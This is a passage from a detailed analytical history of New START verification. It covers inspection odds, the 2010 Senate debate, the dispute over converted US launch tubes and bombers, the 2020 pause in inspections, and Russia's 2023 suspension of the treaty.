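Random checks are therefore much more likely to detect extensive cheating than a few violations. If each overloaded missile carried two extra warheads, three such missiles would give Russia six undeclared warheads, too few to matter much against a limit of 1,550. Sixty would give it 120, and inspectors would probably find one of the overloaded missiles within a year. This fits the American standard for effective verification.

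The 65 per cent chance depends on several assumptions, some of which favour the inspectors. All ten visits must go to missile bases. If half went to air bases, the chance would fall to 41 per cent. Inspectors must also be able to choose any missile, but they could not choose one on a submarine at sea, so a cheating government would want its extra warheads there. The inspectors must count the warheads correctly, and the host must be unable to remove the extra ones after they name the base and before they arrive.

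The host must also repeat the false number at the briefing. If it admitted the true load instead, the count would match the briefing, but the Americans would have a higher figure for the base than in the last data exchange. A government that did this at base after base would soon declare itself over the limit.

Other simplifications make the estimate too low. Inspectors could choose a base where satellite images had shown something odd, rather than picking one at random. A side could also inspect no more than two bases twice in a year, so ten Type One inspections reached at least eight bases. If Russia had ten bases with 30 missiles each and put all its overloaded missiles at one of them, a team that visited every base once would be certain to find an overloaded missile. Scattering them would lower the risk of detection, but more crews would have to know the secret.

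### The argument over verification in 2010

While the Senate was considering the treaty, American supporters and opponents drew opposite conclusions from much the same comparison with START I. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official under George W. Bush, wrote in National Review Online in May 2010 that verification "becomes even more important at low warhead levels". He objected that the United States had given up START I's rules on inspections, telemetry and the monitoring of missile production. The Heritage Foundation's group quoted him in June and discussed the same points at length.

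The reasoning behind Bolton's remark is that the same number of hidden warheads matters more under a lower limit. Fifty would add less than 1 per cent to START I's limit of 6,000, but more than 3 per cent to New START's limit of 1,550. The Heritage group recalled that in the late 1990s, when Washington and Moscow discussed cutting to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads, American officials had thought stricter checks essential. In the group's view, New START set a lower limit but required less checking.

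The treaty's defenders answered that each verification measure should check compliance with a specific limit. Thielmann argued in May that START I needed full telemetry because it capped throw-weight and assigned a warhead count to each missile type, and needed a monitoring post at Votkinsk because it capped mobile missiles separately. New START dropped those caps, so the checks had nothing left to verify. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, defending the treaty, quoted Gates as saying that "we don't need telemetry to monitor compliance with this treaty". Gottemoeller described the five telemetry exchanges a year as a measure for openness only.

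This answered only part of the objection, because the Heritage group regretted losing the old limits as well as the checks on them. Russia could now develop missiles that carried more warheads than before, encrypt most of its test data and share data only from tests of its older missiles. The group cited Russian press reports that the Bulava, a submarine missile declared under START I with six warheads, could carry ten. Thielmann argued that inspectors would see how many warheads a missile actually had. Russia would also quickly reach its limit of 1,550 warheads if it filled large missiles to capacity, and would have to deploy fewer of them. This is a good answer for peacetime but a weaker one for a crisis, when Russia could add uncounted warheads from storage.

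The Heritage group and Thielmann disagreed about what the checks were for. The Heritage group wanted the United States to use them to learn about Russia's new weapons as well as to verify compliance. Thielmann considered such intelligence a welcome extra that could not justify a provision by itself, since each side also had secrets to protect. The Americans could verify New START without full telemetry, as Gates said, but they would know less about Russia's next missile.

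The critics also attacked the inspection procedures, with mixed success. They objected that Russia had 24 hours to bring inspectors to a base, compared with nine under START I. According to the US government's analysis, the longer limit allowed for safe travel and reduced the number of late arrivals caused by bad weather. Gottemoeller pointed out that the host still had to freeze the base within an hour, as under START I. For most of a day, though, the Americans could check the freeze only by satellite. A satellite might detect an open silo door but would not detect men working on a mobile missile inside a garage, so the extra hours mattered more for mobile missiles than for those in silos.

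The Heritage group's concern about covers had a precedent. The State Department had reported in 2005 that some Russian covers were so large that inspectors could not be sure how many re-entry vehicles were underneath. The two sides had already addressed this kind of problem in an understanding on the SS-25, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, which specifies a cover 229 centimetres long and provides for extra measurements and seals during inspections. The Heritage group wanted New START to set a maximum size. The negotiators instead required that covers not prevent an accurate count, and gave inspectors wider rights to see and measure them first. Whether that was enough would depend on how the Russians behaved at the bases.

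The group also warned that neutron detectors might miss a warhead made with highly enriched uranium, which Russia could then pass off as ballast. This objection was harder to answer. Gottemoeller noted that the Bilateral Consultative Commission could approve newer detectors, but she was thinking of ones that were lighter and easier to use. The group was wrong, however, to say that New START had dropped the requirement to prove that extra objects were not nuclear, because Russia still had to satisfy the inspectors of this with or without the detector.

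The group also found a gap in the rules for mobile missiles. Inspectors could not choose a mobile launcher for a warhead count while it was in a maintenance facility. The group suggested that Russia might label whole bases as maintenance facilities and put much of its force out of reach. This was far-fetched, because Russia had to supply a diagram of each mobile-missile base showing the basing areas separately from the maintenance facility, and a base with no basing areas would have stood out. A few launchers in for repair could still escape a count.

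The critics' case was still strongest on mobile missiles. New START no longer limited the size of basing areas, and the group wrote that "the entire country can now be a missile base." The Union of Concerned Scientists answered that mobile missiles still had to be located at missile bases, where inspectors could check them. Supporters also relied on the identifiers that every missile now carried. But at a mobile-missile base, an inspector could read the identifiers only on any stored missiles and on the one deployed missile chosen for the warhead count, so two deployed missiles with the same identifier might go unnoticed for years.

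The group pointed to Russia's record under START I to show that it might exploit such openings. The State Department's 2005 report had found that Russia kept SS-25 launchers outside their declared areas for long periods and moved new launchers to an undeclared site more than 60 miles from the factory. These cases are good evidence that Russia bent the rules, but they also show that the Americans noticed, and in the first case Russia eventually let inspectors in. The group doubted that New START's checks would catch a repeat of the second case.

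Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, conceded that the United States would not have the same oversight of mobile missile production at Votkinsk, but thought the other measures and the START I record would make up for it. That was a reasonable judgment, since Russia was adding so few missiles a year. The Heritage group's claim that the treaty opened the way to "almost unlimited cheating" was unreasonable. To cheat on that scale, Russia would have had to overload or hide so many missiles that ten warhead counts a year, together with satellites, would have had a good chance of finding some. The critics were right, though, that the treaty left a smaller margin of safety if relations turned bad or Russian production sped up.

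### How many inspections took place

In the treaty's first year, each side made all 18 of its permitted inspections, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Both countries opened the second year by starting inspections at the same time, on February 14, 2012. Gottemoeller told reporters that when one side declared an inspection, the other often followed within days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

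Both governments seem to have valued the warhead-counting visits most. The State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows that by October of the second year the Americans had used nine of their ten Type One inspections but only five of their eight Type Two. The Russians had used seven Type One and five Type Two.

The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*, published soon after the treaty's extension in February 2021, reported that the two sides had exchanged 21,727 notifications. That is nearly six a day over ten years. About 860 of them had been sent since September 2020. The final total is higher because Russia kept sending the required notifications until February 2023, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). If the exchange continued at the pace of the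 months after September 2020, the total would have reached roughly 25,000.

The same count put on-site inspections at 328, which is the final total because inspectors made no more visits after March 2020. The treaty allowed each country 18 inspections a year, or 324 between them in nine full years, and the tenth treaty year was only a few weeks old when the visits stopped. The two governments must therefore have used nearly every inspection they were allowed, even after Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had damaged almost every other part of their relationship.

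## The dispute over converted American submarines and bombers

The United States met New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers partly by altering submarine launch tubes and B-52H bombers so they could no longer use nuclear weapons. Russian inspectors saw some of the altered tubes and bombers, but from February 2018 Russia said publicly that it could not confirm the changes, and the two governments never settled the dispute.

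### What conversion required

A country could remove a launcher or bomber from the treaty's count by eliminating it, which meant wrecking it, or by converting it, which meant keeping it for another use.

According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a country that eliminated a bomber by cutting off a wing had to cut somewhere that was obviously not an assembly joint. A country that burned out a missile's solid fuel also had to cut the first-stage casing in half or cut a hole at least a metre wide in it.

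The rules for conversion gave the owner far more choice. A converted launcher or bomber had to be incapable of using the missiles or nuclear weapons it was built for, and the other side had to be able to confirm this. The treaty's protocol let the owner convert a submarine tube by any one of several methods. It could make the tube too short or too narrow for its smallest submarine missile, remove components needed for a launch, or devise its own procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) called the rules "far less demanding" than those of START I.

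Before converting a B-52H, the US Air Force had to give Russia at least 30 days' notice and say which procedure it would use. After converting the first bomber of that type, it had to exhibit the aircraft to Russian inspectors. After each conversion, it had to keep the bomber grounded at a viewing site for 30 days in case Russia wanted to inspect it. The US Navy likewise had to keep each submarine with converted tubes available at its base for 30 days.

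If Russia questioned a procedure that the Americans had devised themselves, the two sides would discuss it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), and the Americans would demonstrate it with diagrams, photographs or a visit. But the country converting its weapons did not have to stop work in the meantime, so it could convert dozens while the other side was still objecting.

The US Senate had foreseen a dispute like this, though it expected Russia to cause it. When it approved the treaty in 2010, it required the president either to certify each year that no conversion or elimination procedure had created ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose, or to list each Russian procedure that "remains ambiguous". The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* reprints this condition.

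### What the Navy and the Air Force did

Each of the Navy's 14 Ohio-class submarines had 24 tubes for Trident II missiles. The Navy closed four tubes on every boat by removing the gas generators, which push the missiles out, and sealing the tubes. This took 56 tubes off the count and left 280. Retiring two submarines would have removed only 48, and the Navy kept all 14 boats in service.

The Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers. The most detailed public description comes from a Russian letter of December 2018, quoted in TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019). The Air Force removed the switch that sends enabling codes to a nuclear weapon, along with its interconnection box, and blocked the switch's position with a plate. It also removed cable connectors and capped wire bundles. The bombers could still drop conventional bombs.

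TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026) points out that nuclear-capable B-52s have identifying antennas on either side of the rear fuselage that are visible from outside. The antennas do not show the state of the wiring, so inspectors had to go aboard to check it.

### How Russia reached a total of 901

At the February 2018 deadline for meeting the limits, the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers and Russia declared 779. Russia's foreign ministry responded that it "could not confirm" that the converted American weapons were incapable of nuclear use, according to Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association.

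That October the ministry gave its own count, reported by the Russian state news agency TASS (2018). The ministry added back the 56 tubes and 41 bombers, included four American training silos, and concluded that the United States was 101 over the limit. The table applies those additions to the State Department's published figures for March 2019, which also came to 800.

| | American count | Russian additions | Russian count |
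|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine launch tubes | 280 | 56 | 336 |
| Land-based launchers | 454 | 4 | 458 |
| Nuclear bombers | 66 | 41 | 107 |
| Total | 800 | 101 | 901 |

Russia's additions would not have put the United States over either of the other two limits. The converted tubes were empty, so they added no deployed missiles or warheads. If all 41 bombers had counted as deployed, the American total of deployed missiles and bombers in February 2018 would have risen from 652 to 693, against a limit of 700. Warheads would have risen from 1,350 to 1,391, against a limit of 1,550.

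Empty launchers still mattered because they made a sudden breakout from the treaty limits easier. In March 2019 the United States had 239 Trident missiles outside its submarines and 71 empty tubes that it counted under the treaty. It could have filled those 71 tubes and still had 168 missiles left, three for every converted tube. The Navy needed some of these missiles for tests and repairs, but it was not short of them.

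The United States also had other ways to expand its deployed force. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* reported that 399 land-based missiles carried one warhead each, and estimated that the force could carry 800. The United States could therefore have added about 400 warheads without reopening any converted submarine launch tubes. The conversions increased Russia's exposure to a sudden American build-up but were not the main cause of that exposure.

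Russia's complaint was weakest on the four training silos. The treaty counted a training silo only if it was a full-scale launcher, and the US government had already explained in its 2010 analysis that these four were not intended or used to launch missiles. They had counted under START I, which gave Russia some reason to ask what had changed. But TWZ found no evidence that they worked as launchers or were connected to a launch complex.

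If the United States had accepted the Russian count, it would have had to give up another 101 launchers and bombers. Giving up all its empty land-based launchers would have covered only 56 of them.

### The American answer

American officials replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could use its regular inspections to check that the changes were still in place.

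The treaty's wording supports the view that a conversion need not be irreversible. Where the negotiators wanted lasting damage, as with scrapped bombers and missile casings, they specified where to cut and how large a hole to make. They set no such rule for conversion, and they listed removing launch components as an acceptable way to convert a submarine's launch tube. A shipyard can usually put back components it has removed.

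Russia had a better argument about whether it could confirm the conversions. Its inspectors had seen the first converted B-52H by the end of 2015 and the altered tubes on one submarine, the USS *West Virginia*. In the December 2018 letter, Russia objected that it could not be sure the other 40 bombers had received the same changes. It had the right to inspect each one after its conversion, but these inspections counted toward its limit of eight Type Two inspections a year, which also had to cover depots and scrapped weapons. Russia could therefore probably check only a sample of the bombers. This was a real limitation, but it was not unique to the conversions, because New START also relied on samples for warhead counts.

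The question belonged in the BCC, but the two governments did not publish what they said there. The letter, which Russia sent unsigned to members of Congress, gives the fullest public account of what the United States offered:

- a written declaration at cabinet level that it did not intend to make the converted B-52Hs nuclear-capable again
- a closer look at the steel plate that sealed the converted tubes.

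Russia called the offers "a step in the right direction" but insufficient, and asked for "additional measures" without settling for any particular one. A declaration of American intentions would not have addressed Russia's complaint, which was about American capabilities. A closer look at the plate would have shown more clearly that the tube was sealed, but that was not really in dispute.

Russia also had reasons to keep the argument going. It warned in the same letter that such problems could disrupt an extension of the treaty after 2021. It also argued that several of its new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, fell outside the treaty, and that American concerns about them mattered far less than the conversions. TWZ concluded that Russia was using the dispute to soften the impact of its own possible violations. Russia agreed to the five-year extension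 in February 2021 with the conversions still unresolved, so it evidently did not think the alleged breach was worth losing the treaty over. It raised the complaint again when it suspended the treaty in 2023.

Bargaining does not fully explain the dispute, however. The two governments disagreed about what "incapable" meant, so they could agree on everything the inspectors saw and still disagree about whether a tube counted. If the word meant that a tube could not launch a missile on the day of the inspection, the visit to the *West Virginia* should have been enough. If it meant that the Navy could not restore the tube later, a visit could only strengthen Russia's case, because the inspectors would see a tube intact apart from some missing parts and a plate.

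More inspections would have resolved Russia's doubts about the other 40 bombers, but not its objection that the changes were reversible. To settle that objection, the governments would have had to agree before the work began on which parts to destroy, or on how long restoring a weapon had to take for it to stop counting toward the treaty's limits. New START let each country convert its weapons without such an agreement. By the time Russia published its complaint, the Americans had finished the conversions and declared a total of 800 that depended on them.

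The American answer also depended on continued inspections, because a reversible change is acceptable to the other side only as long as it can check that nobody has reversed it. After visits stopped in March 2020, Russia could no longer send inspectors to examine the plates or the wiring.

### Plans to reverse the conversions

Before the treaty expired, the United States prepared to reverse the conversions, but it does not appear to have reopened any submarine tubes by October 2026. In 2023 a congressional commission on nuclear strategy called for planning to reopen the tubes and return some B-52Hs to a nuclear role, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*.

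The budget act that President Trump signed in July 2025 included money for the tubes. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told War on the Rocks (2025) that the act included investment in converting them "to accept additional missiles" once New START expired. On 23 February 2026, less than three weeks after the expiry, the Pentagon said it would spend all its money from the act by the end of the fiscal year in September. *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) reports this plan but does not give the amount for the tubes.

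In March Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, told senators that additional launchers at sea would be "very beneficial" (Liang, 2026, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*). Yet in October Andrea Howard, a Navy officer, still put the number of operational tubes at 20 of the 24 on each submarine (Howard, 2026, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*). Howard was arguing for more launchers at sea and would have had every reason to mention reopened tubes. Any capacity gained by reopening tubes would be temporary, since the 12 Columbia-class submarines replacing the Ohio class will have 16 tubes each.

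Less is known about the bombers. In a defence act signed in December 2024, Congress allowed the Air Force to restore their nuclear role after the treaty ended but did not require it to. Sputnik Brasil's *EUA dependem de B-52s envelhecidos enquanto Força Aérea luta para acompanhar* (2026) reported in September that an American campaign to get more B-52s ready to fly was also meant to expand the fleet's nuclear capability. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making that claim, and the reported aim does not show that the Air Force has rewired any aircraft.

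These plans confirm that the conversions were reversible, as Russia had said, though the United States had never claimed they were irreversible. They do not show that the United States exceeded the limit of 800 while the treaty was in force. A tube that could not launch a missile in 2018 met the American reading of the treaty, even if the Navy reopens it later. No treaty has barred the Navy from doing so since February 2026.

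Russia's underlying worry depends more on how quickly the Americans could reverse the changes. The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to some B-52s would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). That is a trivial sum for the Pentagon and suggests fairly simple work, though TWZ reports public disagreement about the cost and difficulty. TWZ also says it is unclear how much effort the submarine tubes would require. If each submarine needed a long stay in a shipyard, the Navy could not reopen its tubes in time for a sudden crisis, and Russian satellites would have a good chance of noticing the work.

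## The 2020 pause and the failed restart of 2022

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections of each other's nuclear bases because of COVID-19, and both expected to resume them once the health risk had passed. Inspections were still paused when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. When the United States tried to restart them that August, Russia withdrew all its sites from inspection.

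### Dating the last inspection

Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, confirmed the pause on 29 March 2020. He told the Russian state news agency TASS that the two governments had agreed to it in writing and that inspections would resume when the coronavirus situation returned to normal (*Decision on halting inspections under New START made upon mutual agreement*). The governments had also postponed a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) planned for March. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told TASS that the pause would last until 1 May.

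Inspections stopped in early 2020, but some later news reports give the impression that they went on for much longer. The Moscow Times' *Russia Suspends Arms Inspections Under Treaty With U.S* (2022), an AFP report from August 2022, described Russia as suspending American inspections that week. The Washington Times (2023) reported in June 2023 that the Biden administration had just halted Russian ones. Both governments did make those decisions, but neither decision interrupted any visits.

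The State Department's running totals confirm that inspections did not resume. In 2021, the Federation of American Scientists counted 328 inspections from these totals, none of them since 1 April 2020. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, gives the same total for 1 February 2023.

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2020), a website that tracks Russia's arsenal, recorded that each side carried out two inspections between 5 February 2020, when the treaty's tenth year began, and the pause. The last inspection therefore took place between 5 February and 29 March 2020. Subtracting those four inspections from the total also shows that both governments had used their full quota in every earlier year.

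### What continued without inspectors

The two governments kept carrying out the parts of the treaty that did not require travel. They exchanged declarations every March and September. The State Department counted 21,293 notifications by 17 December 2020, 24,296 by 18 August 2022 and 25,449 by 1 February 2023. The average rose from about five a day between the first two dates to about seven a day between the last two, so notifications did not slow down after Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2022, two months into the war, Russia notified the United States before testing its new Sarmat missile. The obligation to share telemetry also remained in force.

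The BCC did not meet in 2020. The two sides handled treaty business through ordinary diplomatic channels instead, Topychkanov writes in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

Each side still told the other how many warheads it had deployed, but neither could check the number on site. These are the totals from five of the six declarations between March 2020 and September 2022:

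| Declaration | Russian deployed warheads | American deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 1,326 | 1,373 |
| September 2020 | 1,447 | 1,457 |
| March 2021 | 1,456 | 1,357 |
| March 2022 | 1,474 | 1,515 |
| September 2022 | 1,549 | 1,420 |

Russia's declared total rose by 223 in two and a half years to 1,549, one below the limit. The rise is not necessarily suspicious. The Federation of American Scientists attributes such swings to missiles going in and out of maintenance, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces noted that standing down one regiment of heavy missiles could explain the drop of 100 just before March 2020. But no American had counted the warheads on a Russian missile since the pause began.

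### Why the treaty was extended during the pause

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021 but could be extended by up to five years. Throughout 2020, Russia asked for the full five years without conditions. In return for an extension, the Trump administration's envoy, Marshall Billingslea, pressed for an agreement that included China. American officials also complained of "significant verification deficiencies" in the treaty. In September, Billingslea threatened to raise the "price of admission" if Russia did not accept the American terms.

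The complaint about verification concerned the treaty's permanent rules, not the pause in inspections. According to Topychkanov, both governments said in 2020 that inspections would resume once the health risks had eased. Neither appears to have required a restart date as a condition of extending the treaty.

Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. On 3 February the two governments agreed to extend it by the full five years, although no inspector had travelled for almost a year. If the treaty had expired, both sides would have lost the right to inspect, along with the declarations and notifications they were still exchanging. Two weeks was also too short to negotiate rules for inspecting during a pandemic. The pause affected both countries equally, and the Federation of American Scientists judged soon after the extension that notifications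 and satellites had provided adequate verification in the meantime.

The decision to extend the treaty was sensible, but it left Washington with less leverage. Russia had wanted an extension for more than a year and now had one until 2026. When the United States later pressed for inspections, it could offer only talks on a new treaty.

### Talks on restarting

The two governments began discussing how to resume inspections in mid-2021, according to Arms Control Today. The BCC met that October for the last time before the dispute, according to the Associated Press (*U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*, PBS, 2023). In *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (2022), Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association writes that the talks concerned how to resume inspections safely. The health rules the two sides discussed remain confidential. Ryabkov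 said in August 2022 that the governments had settled some issues and made "significant progress" on others, but that serious disagreements remained.

After the invasion of Ukraine, Washington suspended its separate talks with Moscow on future arms control. The two sides kept discussing inspections (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). But Western governments had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, so Russia now wanted a solution for its inspectors' flights as well as for their health.

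In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, according to the law-journal note, which cites the State Department's January 2023 report to Congress. The word "renew" suggests that the governments had been extending the pause for limited periods since the first one ended on 1 May 2020. In the American view, the ordinary inspection rules applied again once the pause lapsed.

### August 2022

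The United States then notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. On 8 August Russia replied through diplomatic channels that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection, including those where it might have to exhibit weapons. The law-journal note dates the American notice to 8 August and the reply to 9 August, but Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), issued on the evening of 8 August, already reports the reply.

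Ryabkov called the American notice the "trigger" for Russia's decision and "an outright provocation", according to TASS's *Russia paused New START inspections ahead of US plan*. He complained that Washington had tried to inspect "in fact without proper notice". But the treaty required only 32 hours' notice of a team's arrival, and Ryabkov himself said that the Americans had announced an inspection within days. Russia's real objection was that the two sides had not yet agreed on how to restart. It expected them to settle the terms at a BCC meeting before resuming inspections.

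Russia had some reason to expect a further agreement before inspections resumed, since the two governments had begun the pause together and had spent a year discussing how to end it. But the treaty did not require one, and either side could end the pause. The United States was within its rights to seek a short-notice inspection, though doing so in the middle of a war was an unpromising way to start again.

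Russia cited Part Five, Section I, paragraph 5 of the protocol to justify the withdrawal. The paragraph lets the inspected side exempt sites temporarily "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty", as quoted in *Temporary Measures*, a report by the Russian defence publication DFNC.

American officials had said in 2010 that the exemption clause was meant to keep inspectors away from sites involved in important operations unrelated to the US-Russian nuclear relationship. Their examples were an air base supporting a military campaign and a site damaged by a natural disaster. They expected exemptions to be infrequent, with an explanation each time.

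On that reading, Russia might have had a case for exempting the bomber bases it was using to attack Ukraine. The same case would have been much harder to make for every missile field, submarine base and depot in the country, and Russia did not try. It instead gave the general reason that its own inspectors could not travel. The State Department later called the exemption invalid because Russia had "not cited any specific conditions at any specific facilities". The clause sets no limit on how many sites a country may exempt or for how long, which gave Russia room to argue. But the right to inspect would mean very little if a country could close every site until the other side met its demands.

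The ministry promised that the exemption was temporary and that Russia would cancel it "immediately" once the two sides had solved the problems.

### Could Russian inspectors reach the United States?

Russia claimed that conditions in 2022 let American inspectors into Russia while "de facto depriving" Russia of its own right to inspect. The U.S. State Department gave the fullest American answer in March 2023, in *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty*.

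| Russian complaint, August 2022 | American answer, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| US allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors | Russia's inspection planes had "viable air routes" |
| Normal flights between the two countries had stopped | Inspectors could use commercial flights |
| Countries along the way had tightened their visa rules for inspectors and crews | Inspectors had the necessary visas |
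| Russia had difficulty paying for services during inspections | No sanctions prevented Russia from using its inspection rights |

The two governments were partly addressing different problems. Russia complained mostly about other countries' airspace and transit visas, which Washington did not control. The Russian ministry said it had asked those countries about the flights and received no answer. The Americans replied mostly about entry to the United States and did not publish the routes they had in mind. Commercial travel was possible through countries such as Turkey that still had flights to both, but it was slower and less convenient than taking an inspection plane. According to the ministry, American teams had no such trouble getting to Russia.

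The evidence favours the American position on whether Russian inspectors could enter the United States. In June 2023 the United States retaliated against Russia by revoking its inspectors' visas and cancelling the standard clearances for its aircraft, as the Associated Press reported in Sentinel Colorado (2023), so Russia must still have had both. This does not prove that every inspector had a valid visa ten months earlier, but it does not suggest that the US government was trying to keep Russians out.

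Russia could have tested the American assurances by announcing an inspection of its own and filing a flight plan, which the treaty obliged the United States to approve, but it does not appear to have done so. A refusal would have given Moscow much better evidence than its general complaint did.

The ministry's COVID argument was weaker. The ministry cited more than 120,000 new American cases a day and said its priority was its inspectors' health. That was a reason for Russia to delay sending its own teams, but not a reason to stop American teams from visiting Russian bases with precautions, since their government was willing to take the risk.

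American intelligence analysts gave a more balanced account in private than the State Department gave in public. The National Intelligence Council's *Nuclear Arms Control Takes Back Seat to the War in Ukraine* (2022), a memo written four days after the withdrawal and declassified in 2024, judged that Russia had probably acted out of frustration with American military and intelligence support for Ukraine. The analysts thought the Kremlin probably saw the pandemic and flight restrictions as a way to keep stalling. But they also listed as a probable factor Russia's uncertainty about whether it could support inspections "amid sanctions and restrictions on Russian aircraft". The memo carries some weight because it was not written for the public and acknowledged a difficulty that American spokesmen later played down. It is still a guess about another government's motives, and the published version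 has large deletions.

Access in August 2022 was therefore unequal, but Russia exaggerated when it claimed that it had in effect lost its inspection rights. A government mainly concerned about transit could have asked for an agreed air corridor or named the countries whose permission it needed, and kept its own sites open in the meantime. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Ryabkov later said Washington had offered "too little too late" on inspections and other disputes, which suggests that the Americans had made some offers.

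Russia also had something to gain from inspections in the United States. The State Department said in the same March 2023 document that the two sides had reached an understanding on extra voluntary measures to address Russia's concerns about the converted submarine tubes. Russian inspectors would have had to travel to American bases to use those measures.

### The cancelled meeting in Cairo

For a few months a restart still looked possible. In late August, at a United Nations conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, American and Russian diplomats both accepted draft wording that committed them to the "full implementation" of New START. Russia then blocked the document for other reasons. Washington refused to discuss a successor treaty until inspections resumed, according to Wan's *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*, a chapter of the Stockholm institute's later yearbook.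 This put little pressure on Moscow, which was in no hurry for such talks while fighting in Ukraine.

The two sides agreed to hold a BCC meeting in Cairo, starting on 29 November. It would have been the first in a year, and inspections were to be a main topic. Russia told Washington on 28 November that it was postponing the meeting, according to *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022). The law-journal note dates the decision to four days before the meeting was due to open.

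Ryabkov blamed both the war and American failures to carry out the treaty fully, and said the decision had come from the "political level". He first called it a postponement, not a cancellation, but later said, "It's just been canceled." The State Department said every topic Russia had asked for was on the agenda.

The cancellation weakened Russia's explanation for closing its sites to inspectors. In August it had said that it wanted to settle the travel problems through the BCC before inspections resumed, but in November it called off the meeting where it could have done so. By early December, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov was saying that it was impossible to discuss strategic stability while ignoring events in Ukraine, so agreement on flights and visas would no longer have been enough.

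### The finding of January 2023

On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with New START because it had refused to allow inspections and to reschedule the Cairo meeting. The treaty required a BCC session to begin within 45 days of the requested date, in this case by 13 January.

The department did not find that Russia had exceeded the treaty's central limits. It judged that Russia was probably under the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022. But because Russia had last declared 1,549 and nobody had inspected its missiles, the department could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout the year. It also concluded that Russia's noncompliance did not threaten American national security. A senior official told The Wall Street Journal that both breaches were "easily remedied".

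Russia had only to admit an inspection team and attend a meeting, but there were political obstacles. Anatoly Antonov, the Russian ambassador in Washington, replied that there could be no progress on arms control unless the United States gave up its aim of inflicting a "strategic defeat" on Russia. Three weeks after the report, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty.

### Would a restart date have helped?

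New START had no clause for pausing all inspections, so the two governments had to improvise a pause in March 2020, which they set to end on 1 May. They could extend it whenever it suited both of them, and they did so for two years. By the time one side refused another extension, Russia was at war and Western governments had closed their airspace to Russian planes.

A firmer clause could have set a restart date that the two sides could not keep postponing, and required them to agree on testing, quarantine and travel before then. If inspections had resumed on 1 September 2021, each side could have made about nine visits at the usual pace in the nearly six months before the invasion. The last checked record of Russia's forces would then have dated from early 2022 instead of early 2020. Working health rules for inspectors would also have been in place, so neither government could have treated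 them as unsettled in August 2022.

It is less certain that the date would have held. COVID-19 was still spreading widely in late 2021, and both governments might have agreed to ignore the clause, as parties to a treaty can. The clause also would not have affected the airspace closures of 2022. Russia could have accepted a restart in 2021 and still exempted its sites from inspection after the invasion.

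A restart date set after the invasion would probably not have brought the inspectors back, since Russia missed the treaty's clear 45-day deadline for BCC meetings. To deal with the withdrawal of August 2022, the negotiators would have needed tighter wording in the exemption clause, such as a requirement to name each site, give a specific reason for exempting it and reopen it after a fixed number of days. Russia could have broken that rule too, but it would have found it harder to claim that the treaty allowed it to close every site.

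## Russia's suspension of the treaty in 2023

Vladimir Putin told the Russian parliament on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Less than two weeks earlier, the Russian foreign ministry had "reaffirmed its unwavering commitment" to the treaty, as *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* records. No inspector had visited a base for nearly three years, so the suspension mainly affected the data exchanges and notifications that had continued.

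### The speech and the formal notice

Putin stressed that Russia was "not withdrawing from the Treaty", according to Asia-Plus' *Russia suspends participation in last remaining nuclear treaty with US* (2023). He said Western governments wanted "to deal us a strategic defeat" and were "meddling with our nuclear facilities", according to Interfax's *Russia suspends participation in New START, not withdrawing from it*. He also criticised Western leaders for claiming that the treaty was unconnected to the war in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Putin suspends participation in New START Treaty* (2023). Interfax's English report printed that claim as Putin's own view, reversing his meaning.

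Both chambers of parliament approved a suspension law the next day. Putin signed it on 28 February and it took effect immediately, according to *Russia suspends participation* (2023), a post on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces website. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin signs law suspending Russia's participation in New START treaty* (2023) reports that the law left any decision to resume participation to the president. Russia formally notified the United States on the day of the signing.

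The suspension covered nearly all the treaty's checks:

- Inspections. Russia would neither host American teams nor send its own.
- Data exchange. Russia did not provide the declaration due on 30 March 2023, or any later one.
- Notifications. Russia stopped sending them on 28 February.
- Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). The United States proposed an emergency session in March, and Russia promptly rejected it, according to the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*.

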